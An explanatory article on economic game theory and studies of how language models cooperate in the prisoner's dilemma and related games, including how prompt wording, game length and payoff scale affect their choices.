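# Cooperation and social preferences of language models in economic games

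## What games are used, and what counts as cooperation?

Economic games are small, artificial situations in which each player's earnings depend on the other players' choices as well as their own. Economists and psychologists use them to study cooperation, fairness and trust because the rules specify how each choice affects every player's earnings. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games, in 1950. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As Affonso (2026) points out in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, companies increasingly use these models as agents that buy, negotiate and settle disputes for people. It therefore matters in practice whether such agents reach results that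 suit both sides.

Researchers study whether a model makes the cooperative move and whether both players end up better off than they would under self-interested play. They also study the model's social preferences, meaning the weight its choices give to other players' payoffs and to equality. A cooperative move alone doesn't reveal these preferences, because a player may cooperate out of concern for the other player or to encourage cooperation in later rounds.

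### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating helps the other player but leaves the cooperator with a lower payoff than defecting would. Each player gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker payoff S.

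The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace both conditions to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah (1965). The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 satisfy both, since 5 > 3 > 1 > 0 and 2 × 3 > 5 + 0. In the table, a player's own payoff comes first.

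| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who cares only about points will defect whatever they expect the other to do. Game theorists call such a move dominant. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Yet it leaves each player with 1 point, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. A social dilemma is any game with this structure, in which each player gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated.

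### Playing more than once

Backward induction is the standard argument that repeating the game does not lead to cooperation if both players know when it will end, even though a player can punish a defection in the next round. In the last of ten rounds, no later round remains for punishment, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that nothing they do then will affect round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

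The argument requires each player to be sure that the other will follow it, and even a small doubt can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player in a ten-round game with the payoffs above thinks the opponent may be using a grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good. Against that opponent, playing the grim trigger earns 30 points, while constant defection earns 14. Against an opponent who always defects, the grim trigger earns 9 and constant defection earns 10. Playing the grim trigger therefore risks one point for a possible gain of 16, so it beats constant defection on average whenever the chance of meeting another grim trigger is above 1 in 17.

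People seem to respond to something like this calculation. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a four-round game with mild payoffs to an eight-round game with harsher ones, choosing the payoffs so that the break-even belief was the same in both. Subjects cooperated in the first round at similar rates in the two games, although backward induction takes more steps in the longer one. With practice, subjects settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting afterwards. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from round five is to defect from round four, so the first defection gradually moved earlier from game to game. In the eight-round game with mild payoffs, first-round cooperation was still near 90% after thirty games.

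The theory changes when nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, and that the opponent plays the grim trigger. Cooperating forever earns R in every round, with an expected total of R/(1 − δ). Defecting earns T once and then P for as long as the game lasts, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

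which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so two self-interested players can keep cooperating if the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is a milder threat because it forgives a defector who returns to cooperating. An opponent can exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation. With these payoffs, deterring alternation requires a higher continuation probability of at least (T − R)/(R − S), or two thirds.

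Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game is expected to last. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers. In the first round of their seventh repeated game, 14% of subjects cooperated where the threshold was not met, and 49% where it was. Many people defect even when the threshold is met, partly because of the sucker payoff, which doesn't affect the threshold but matters to anyone unsure of their partner. A stricter test is whether the grim trigger does better than constant defection against an opponent equally likely to be playing either. For the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. In games that passed the stricter test, Dal Bó and Fréchette found 56% cooperation.

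### The other games

Two related games each differ from the prisoner's dilemma in a single payoff. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) separate two motives for defecting, both present in the prisoner's dilemma: greed, when T is greater than R, and fear, when P is greater than S.

If T is lowered from 5 to 2, the only remaining reason to defect is fear that the other player will. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so both would cooperate if each trusted the other to do so.

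If T returns to 5 and P drops from 1 to −1, greed is the only remaining reason to defect. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The best reply to a cooperator is to defect, but mutual defection is now the worst result for both players, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Demir and colleagues count both this game and the previous one as social dilemmas, but neither meets the narrower definition, which requires defection to be the better choice whatever the other player does.

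Battle of the sexes is a coordination game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. They might get 3 and 2 points if both choose the first option, 2 and 3 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. In a repeated game, cooperation usually means alternating between the options, since neither is the cooperative one by itself. Alternating gives each player an average of 2.5 points per round, but the players need some way to settle whose preferred option comes first.

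A public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. For example, four players might each hold 20 points and put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the players. Each point contributed returns half a point to its giver and two points to the group. Players finish with 40 points each if everyone gives everything, and 20 if nobody gives anything. Cooperation in this game is a matter of degree, and researchers measure it as the share of their points that players contribute.

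In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other must accept the split. The recipient cannot retaliate or return the favor, so this game is the most direct measure of generosity among the games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and the responder can accept it or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible.

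In the trust game, a sender chooses how much of a sum of money to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver then chooses how much to return. Sending money increases the total, but a self-interested receiver would return nothing, and a sender who expected that would send nothing.

In any of these games, the experimenter may give both players the same payoffs for the same choices, or give one player larger payoffs than the other.

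### Putting a number on concern for others

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the most common way of writing social preferences down, in 1999. For two players, where x is one's own payoff and y the other's, the value of an outcome is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The envy parameter α measures how much a player dislikes each point by which they trail the other player, and the guilt parameter β measures how much they dislike each point by which they lead. A player with both parameters at zero cares only about their own points.

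If a player in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game expects the other to cooperate, cooperating gives both players 3 points, which the player values at 3. Defecting gives the player 5 points and the other 0, which the player values at 5 − 5β because of the five-point lead. Cooperating is at least as attractive when 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, that is, when guilt (β) is at least 0.4. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − S).

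Whether a player cooperates depends on what they expect the other player to do, as well as on guilt. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 point, while cooperating earns nothing and leaves the player five points behind, so no amount of guilt makes cooperating worthwhile. A player with guilt above 0.4 is in effect playing a stag hunt, willing to cooperate only with a cooperator. With guilt at 0.6 and no envy, cooperating makes sense if the other player is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Envy makes the player more cautious, and at an envy of 0.5 the threshold rises to 78%. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma therefore does not prove that a player is indifferent to the other, because a player who cares may also defect if they expect defection.

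Researchers therefore turn to games of division. In a dictator game, each point given away lowers the giver's score by one and their lead by two. A player should give only if their guilt is above 0.5, and should then split the points equally. Someone with guilt of 0.45 would cooperate with a cooperator but give nothing as a dictator. The formula is crude in this respect, because a gift of three points out of ten fits only a guilt of exactly 0.5.

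Responders' choices in the ultimatum game reveal their envy (α). An offer of 2 points out of 10 is worth 2 − 6α to the responder, who should refuse it if envy is above one third. An offer of 4 should be refused only if envy is above 2. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used this game to fit both parameters to language models, inferring envy from the rejection of low offers and guilt from offers that were higher than necessary. The inference about guilt is less reliable, because a selfish proposer who expects a low offer to be refused will also offer more.

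### How a language model plays

Language models play these games entirely through text. Affonso, who tested 25 models on 38 games, wrote prompts that contained the rules, both players' earlier moves and a question about which option to choose this round. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rules gave the number of rounds and described the payoffs in words (3 points each if both choose option J, 1 point each if both choose option F, and so on). A program recorded each answer, calculated the points, added the round to the history and sent the next prompt. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters because the words "cooperate" and "defect" might steer the answer, and the program randomly varied the letters and their order.

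Ross and colleagues arranged the text a little differently, with the rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and each turn in the user's message. They gave a model each prompt 100 times because models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different choices. Before interpreting a model's choices, they also checked that it could work out who would receive what, since a mistake in arithmetic could otherwise look like a social preference. Six of their nine models, which dated from 2023 and early 2024, passed this check for the ultimatum game.

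Models usually play for points instead of money. The students in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues took home between $12.29 and $34.70 depending on how they played, but a model takes home nothing, so the experimenter has to assume that it treats a larger number as a better result. A model's envy and guilt parameters therefore summarize its choices, and are little evidence of whether it has anything to gain or lose.

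The usual summary of such an experiment is the cooperation rate, the share of a model's decisions that are cooperative. Two rates are comparable only if the games and the opponents match. The opponent matters a lot: over ten rounds, a player using tit-for-tat will cooperate 100% of the time with an opponent who always cooperates and 10% of the time with one who always defects. In Affonso's experiments, nine of the most capable models faced only fixed strategies like these, while the other sixteen also played one another and themselves. The headline rates also pool several prisoner's dilemmas with public goods games and other shared-resource problems.

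A model's answers also depend on its training, which usually includes reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network to predict which one people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This strengthens whatever raters tend to like, which may include sounding fair or considerate. The reward can also be a task score, which a program computes by checking a mathematical answer, running code or counting the points won in a game. Only the score then matters, so the effect on cooperation depends on what it measures. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, rewarding a model for its own points pushes it towards defection, while rewarding it for the two players'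 combined points pushes it towards cooperation, because cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does.

### How people play

Studies of language models often set their results beside averages for human subjects. Affonso collected the following from reviews of earlier experiments.

| Game | Average human behaviour |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | about 37% cooperate |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, known last round | 10 to 20% cooperate in that round |
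| Public goods | players contribute about 38% of their points |
| Ultimatum | proposers offer about 40% |
| Trust | senders pass on about 50%; receivers return about 37% of the tripled sum |

People cooperate well short of fully, but far more than the zero predicted for self-interested players. The trust figures imply that a sender gets back about 1.1 points for every point sent, so people who trust strangers roughly break even.

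Affonso credits the 37% figure to Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, a review of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Gächter and colleagues re-examined the 73 games in that collection that people had played once or against changing partners, and found that only 36 met both payoff conditions. In their own two main experiments, where every game met both, cooperation ranged from 28 to 49% among students and from 40 to 64% among online workers, depending on the payoffs. In a preliminary experiment with 62 people and a wider spread of payoffs, cooperation ranged from 37 to 77%. Cooperation rose most reliably with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. One game in the main experiments paid 800, 500, 200 and 20, close to a scaled-up version of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, 38% of the students cooperated, as did 40% and 53% of two groups of online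 workers, so a model that cooperates half the time in a single game is within the human range.

The last-round figure looks somewhat high for people with practice. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments and found that in most versions of the game, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. Experience also matters in open-ended games. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the chance of another round affected people only slightly in their first repeated game but strongly by their fifteenth. A model whose prompt contains only the current game has no such practice, although its training data may well have included descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma.

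## How do language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate, but in recent studies most cooperate with a cooperator and stop once the other player defects. Older models were less consistent. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the opponent always cooperated. Llama 2 switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating when the opponent's probability of cooperating exceeded about two thirds. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within ten rounds. When its prompt contained the whole history, it gradually resumed and cooperated fully after round 50, but this did not happen when the prompt showed only the last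 ten rounds. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, GPT-4, by contrast, did not cooperate again after its opponent defected once.

### Cooperation rates in 25 models

Affonso's April 2026 study covers many more models, with 25 from seven developers in 51,906 trials. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games that call for skill. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, and scores for strategic depth (how many steps ahead a model reasons in guessing games and similar tasks) ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. The same calculation on the 25 cooperation rates gives about 0.5.

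Affonso proposes that models learn strategic skill from mathematical and logical text that all developers use, while cooperation depends on later training that each developer does differently. This is plausible, but Affonso acknowledges that the study cannot isolate the effect of any training step because it compares finished models.

Cooperation fell from one generation of small OpenAI models to the next, and rose in Google's Flash series.

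| Small OpenAI models | Cooperation | Google Flash models | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Neither trend holds among the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 only 23.0%, and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7%. Among the Mini models, defection rose from about 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 94% in GPT-5 Mini. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The factor of 33 is GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate divided by that of GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model of the later generation.

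The figures for the frontier models are less precise than those for the smaller models. Affonso ran each of the nine frontier models once against each fixed strategy in each game, which produced 56 to 90 cooperation trials per model, compared with 262 to 616 for the smaller ones. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.4 (40 to 57%) and Gemini 3 Pro (47 to 65%) are too wide to rank the two. The rates for the four larger Claude models, 69 to 71.5%, are still somewhat distinct from those of the other frontier models, which faced the same strategies.

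The rates also pool ten games, and in some of them steady cooperation isn't the best outcome for the pair. Four of the ten are prisoner's dilemmas, and three of those have R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the harshest of these three, T is 7, so two players who take turns exploiting each other each average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. Yet cooperation rates range from 1.5 to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8% among Google's, so knowing which of these two companies made a model is little help in predicting how it will play. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found only small differences between developers when three newer models faced the same scripted opponents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated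 57% of the time, GPT-5.2 54% and Gemini 3 52%. The opponent made a much larger difference, as the three models cooperated 91% of the time with generous opponents and 18% with extortionate ones.

### Responses to cooperation and defection

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated right after its opponent had cooperated, and right after its opponent had defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
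|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of these models reciprocate, and for a reciprocator the overall cooperation rate depends heavily on how often its opponents defect. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, cooperated 39.8% of the time overall, some 30 points below its larger relatives. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku was one of the sixteen models that also played one another, and its opponents had cooperated in only 50% of the preceding rounds, against 72% for Opus 4.6. Had Haiku responded in the same way to opponents as cooperative as those of Opus, it would have cooperated in about

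0.685 × 0.72 + 0.051 × 0.28 ≈ 0.51

of rounds after the first, instead of 0.37. That closes a little under half of the gap. The correction is rough, because a model earns some of its opponents' cooperation: tit-for-tat cooperates more with a player who cooperates. GPT-5 Nano's rate would be about 2% at most with any mix of opponents, so the distance between the top and the bottom of the ranking is real.

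A player using tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects, and Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to this. Affonso places the Gemini 3 models in a separate class of "grudge-holders", which resemble the grim trigger, because they cooperated after fewer than 3% of defections. The rates don't justify this distinction, because tit-for-tat would count as a grudge-holder too. The difference is also tiny, since Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181.

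The two strategies can be told apart only by whether the player forgives a defector who returns to cooperation. The Gemini models' lower rates of cooperation after the other player cooperates would fit a strategy that never forgives, but unprovoked defection in the last round also lowers those rates.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the oddest case. It cooperated more often after its opponents defected (22%) than after they cooperated (14%), so an opponent would have done best to defect constantly. Affonso treats this as part of the model's "strategic personality". But in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model cooperated in 100% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions, regardless of how much history the prompt contained. A model's cooperation rate can therefore change completely from one set-up to another.

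### The strategies of five models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked models what they would do in every possible situation, rather than observing games as they were played. The prompt gave the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the length of the interaction ("several rounds") and the result of the previous round. Each model answered 50 times for the first round and 50 times for each of the four possible previous results. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative in each case.

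| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers match the grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4's match Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the opponent did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and changes it otherwise. GPT-5 falls between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. Llama 3.3 70B resembles generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make answers nearly repeatable, so 50 identical answers are weaker evidence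 than 50 independent ones would be.

If the game never ends, each of these strategies is in Nash equilibrium with a copy of itself. If it has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies still are. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, shows why. A constant defector earns 5 points against it in the first round, 1 in the second, when Forgiver retaliates, then 5 again, and so on. This averages 3 points per round, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so even a small chance of the game ending makes defection slightly better. With a 50% chance of ending after each round, a defector can expect 7.3 points in total and a cooperator 6.

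The strategy also depends on how much history the prompt includes. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 retaliated for two rounds before trying cooperation again. A constant defector would then earn 5, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.3 per round, so defection is no longer advantageous in a long game. Affonso's prompts contained the full history, which may partly explain why the Claude models there cooperated so rarely after a defection.

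#### Changing the length of the game and the payoffs

A shorter expected game should make players less willing to cooperate. Pal and colleagues told the models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%, where 50% is exactly the grim trigger's threshold for these payoffs. At all four probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver and Llama 3.3 70B played the grim trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less when the expected game was shorter. Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 49 answers out of 50 to less than half, and GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting the opponent fell from 43 answers to 9. Even so, neither model's strategy was a Nash equilibrium at any of the four probabilities, whereas Llama's was at all of them.

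In another set of prompts, each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and x points if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 + x points and the cooperator earned none. A player therefore gains x points by defecting, whatever the other does, and the grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the game continues with a probability of at least x/10. As x rose from 1 to 9, the number of answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the first round fell from 46 to 5, and the number in which GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection fell from 49 to 24. After a round of mutual cooperation, however, all five models almost always continued to cooperate.

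Claude Sonnet 4 again did not adjust, which would lower its score against some opponents. At x = 9, a constant defector would average 14 points per round against Claude's strategy, while Claude would average 4.5. A cooperator would average 10 against the same strategy.

#### Adding one sentence to the prompt

The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than either of these changes. The original prompt already said that a player's final reward was their total points. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in the first round, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated in all 50 answers. When the prompt said "Be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated unconditionally.

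The instruction to maximize points was self-defeating. Pal and colleagues calculated what the five strategies would earn against one another and themselves in games with a 1% chance of ending after each round. Without the instruction, Claude's average points per round, summed over its five pairings, were 15.0, the most that steady cooperation can earn. With it, Claude's total was 6.8, while Llama, which played the grim trigger, got 9.0. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini behaved as if they had been told to get the most points from the current round, although a player who wants many points in a long game should usually try cooperation first.

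Claude's strategy also came first in 12 of 15 such tournaments without competitive or cooperative wording. This is weak evidence that the strategy is good, because nearly all the strategies it faced were cooperative. In the baseline tournament, GPT-5 had the highest total, 14.9793, and Claude was second with 14.9792.

### Cooperation in the last round

Affonso told the models which round would be the last. The table shows how often they cooperated at the start and end of ten-round games.

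| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate was far above the 10 to 20% typical of people and hardly changed between rounds nine and ten. It seems to have treated the last round like any other, cooperating with opponents that were still cooperating and defecting against the rest. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. This is a good reply to an opponent who cooperates until somebody defects, though full backward induction would have meant defecting from the first round.

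Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for the Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round. Affonso also allows that the models may not apply backward induction to cooperation. But a model doesn't need backward induction to defect in the last round. It only has to notice that no round follows, since defecting is then the better move whatever the opponent does.

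Pal and colleagues provide a sharper test because they also ran a single-round game and told the models there would be no further interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 8, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in all 50. The five models then played ten-round games against one another and themselves, knowing the number of rounds. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, while the other four cooperated in every round.

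Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defected in a single game but cooperated in the last round of a repeated game, even though the payoffs were the same and no rounds followed in either case. Their defection in the single game is evidence against a general commitment to cooperating. It also shows that they can choose the self-interested move when the prompt makes it plain that there are no later rounds. The simplest explanation for their cooperation in the last round is that they continue the pattern set by nine rounds of mutual cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found something similar in smaller models of up to 32 billion parameters. The largest cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but none of them reasoned backwards from a known last round.

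Concern for the other player could still produce the same result. A player who feels enough guilt to cooperate, but only with a cooperator, might expect a stranger to defect in a single game but expect a partner who has cooperated for nine rounds to do so again. Another possible explanation is that the model expects the other player's choices to match its own. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied seven frontier models and found that models cooperated more when they inferred such a match, even with a stranger. Nine rounds of identical moves might lead a model to infer one.

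Telling a model in a single game that the other player has already cooperated could separate these explanations. A player with enough guilt should then cooperate. A model that only continues a pattern would have none to continue, and one that relies on matching choices would gain nothing by cooperating, since the other player's move is already fixed. Affonso's games all lasted at least five rounds, so they don't include this test, and Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation could have any of these causes.

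## Do higher payoffs change what models choose?

An experimenter can raise a game's payoffs in several ways, which have different effects in theory. One way is to raise only T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If T rises from 5 to 7 in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a player needs a guilt parameter of at least 0.57, instead of 0.4, to cooperate with a cooperator. Players who use the grim trigger need at least a 67% chance of another round, instead of 50%, to sustain cooperation. It is therefore sensible to cooperate less after such a change, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did so in some situations when Pal and colleagues increased the gain from defecting.

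An experimenter can also multiply every payoff by the same number, which should not change the model's choices, or tell a story with grave consequences, such as an arms race or a medical disaster. A story can raise the stakes, but it also brings in moral considerations and people outside the game.

### Why multiplying every payoff should have no effect

The payoff scale, λ, is the number by which the experimenter multiplies every payoff. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. At a payoff scale of 1, cooperating earns pR + (1 − p)S on average and defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P. At a payoff scale of 10 both averages are ten times as large, so the better choice stays the same. The threshold for cooperation in an open-ended game doesn't move either, because λ cancels:

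(λT − λR)/(λT − λP) = (T − R)/(T − P).

The result also holds for a player with Fehr–Schmidt preferences. Multiplying both players' payoffs multiplies the gap between them by the same number, so

U(λx, λy) = λx − α · max(λy − λx, 0) − β · max(λx − λy, 0) = λ · U(x, y).

The player therefore ranks the outcomes in the same order as before, however much envy or guilt they feel. (Multiplying only one player's payoffs would create an unequal game, to which this argument doesn't apply.)

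This property, scale invariance, fails if a player also cares about something that doesn't grow with the payoffs. Suppose a player expects the other player to cooperate, and values keeping to a principle of cooperation at 2.5 points. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, defecting gains 2 points, so the player cooperates. If the payoffs are multiplied by 10, defecting gains 20 points, so the player defects. Scale invariance can also fail for large sums of money, since most people value a second million dollars less than the first.

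### One game at ten payoff scales

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested scale invariance on five models: Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and a version of Grok 4.20 that doesn't reason before it answers. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself and knew the number of rounds. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation in which each player should minimize its penalty. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got no penalty and the cooperator got 10.

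The ten payoff scales ran from 0.01, where the largest penalty was 0.1, to 1,000, where it was 10,000. Han and colleagues wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also gave each player a one-line persona, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", in all four pairings. With ten repetitions of every combination, each model played 2,000 games, for a total of 200,000 decisions. The table shows the cooperation rates at six of the scales, and the lowest and highest rates across all ten.

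| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 45.2% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 37.1 to 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 64.4% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 43.8 to 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 87.2% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 68.2 to 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 41.1% | 39.9 to 49.4% |
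| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 27.4 to 91.0% |

Ten averages will differ somewhat by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how widely the averages would vary by chance alone. For every model, at most about 0.25% of the shuffles produced a spread as wide as the real one, so all five models violated scale invariance. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more at larger scales, while Qwen cooperated a little less. These opposing changes partly cancel out, so the average of the five models varied by only 15 percentage points, compared with 64 for Grok alone.

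Much of the change occurred at the smallest scales. Grok's cooperation rate tripled between scales of 0.01 and 0.25, then stayed above 60%. Across the six scales from 1 to 1,000, cooperation rates varied by 3 percentage points for Qwen, 5 for Claude, 9 for Gemini, 10 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 26 for Grok. Most experiments use whole-number payoffs, so using 300 points instead of 3 would matter only moderately for the first four models. It would matter a lot for Grok, which cooperated 88% of the time at a scale of 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. A general tendency to cooperate more when more is at stake would not explain the drop at 100.

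The payoff scale directly affected choices even in the first round, when players had seen only the instructions and had no history of play to respond to. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points across the scales and Gemini's by 37, both more than in later rounds.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the way the numbers were written could explain the effect. In a small test with Gemini, adding a third decimal place changed cooperation by about one point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten. Trailing zeros are therefore an unlikely explanation, although models may process fractions differently from whole numbers in other ways. When they repeated Gemini's games at four scales, the cooperation rates differed from the originals by at most four points, so its results are fairly repeatable.

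#### The language of the prompt

Payoff scale affected cooperation most in English for every model except Claude. Grok's cooperation rate in English rose from 14% at a scale of 0.01 to 100% at a scale of 10. Between the same two scales, GPT-5.4 Nano's rate rose from 45% to 87% in English but fell from 75% to 67% in French. Claude's rate changed little in English but fell in French from 65% at a scale of 0.01 to 33% at 0.5.

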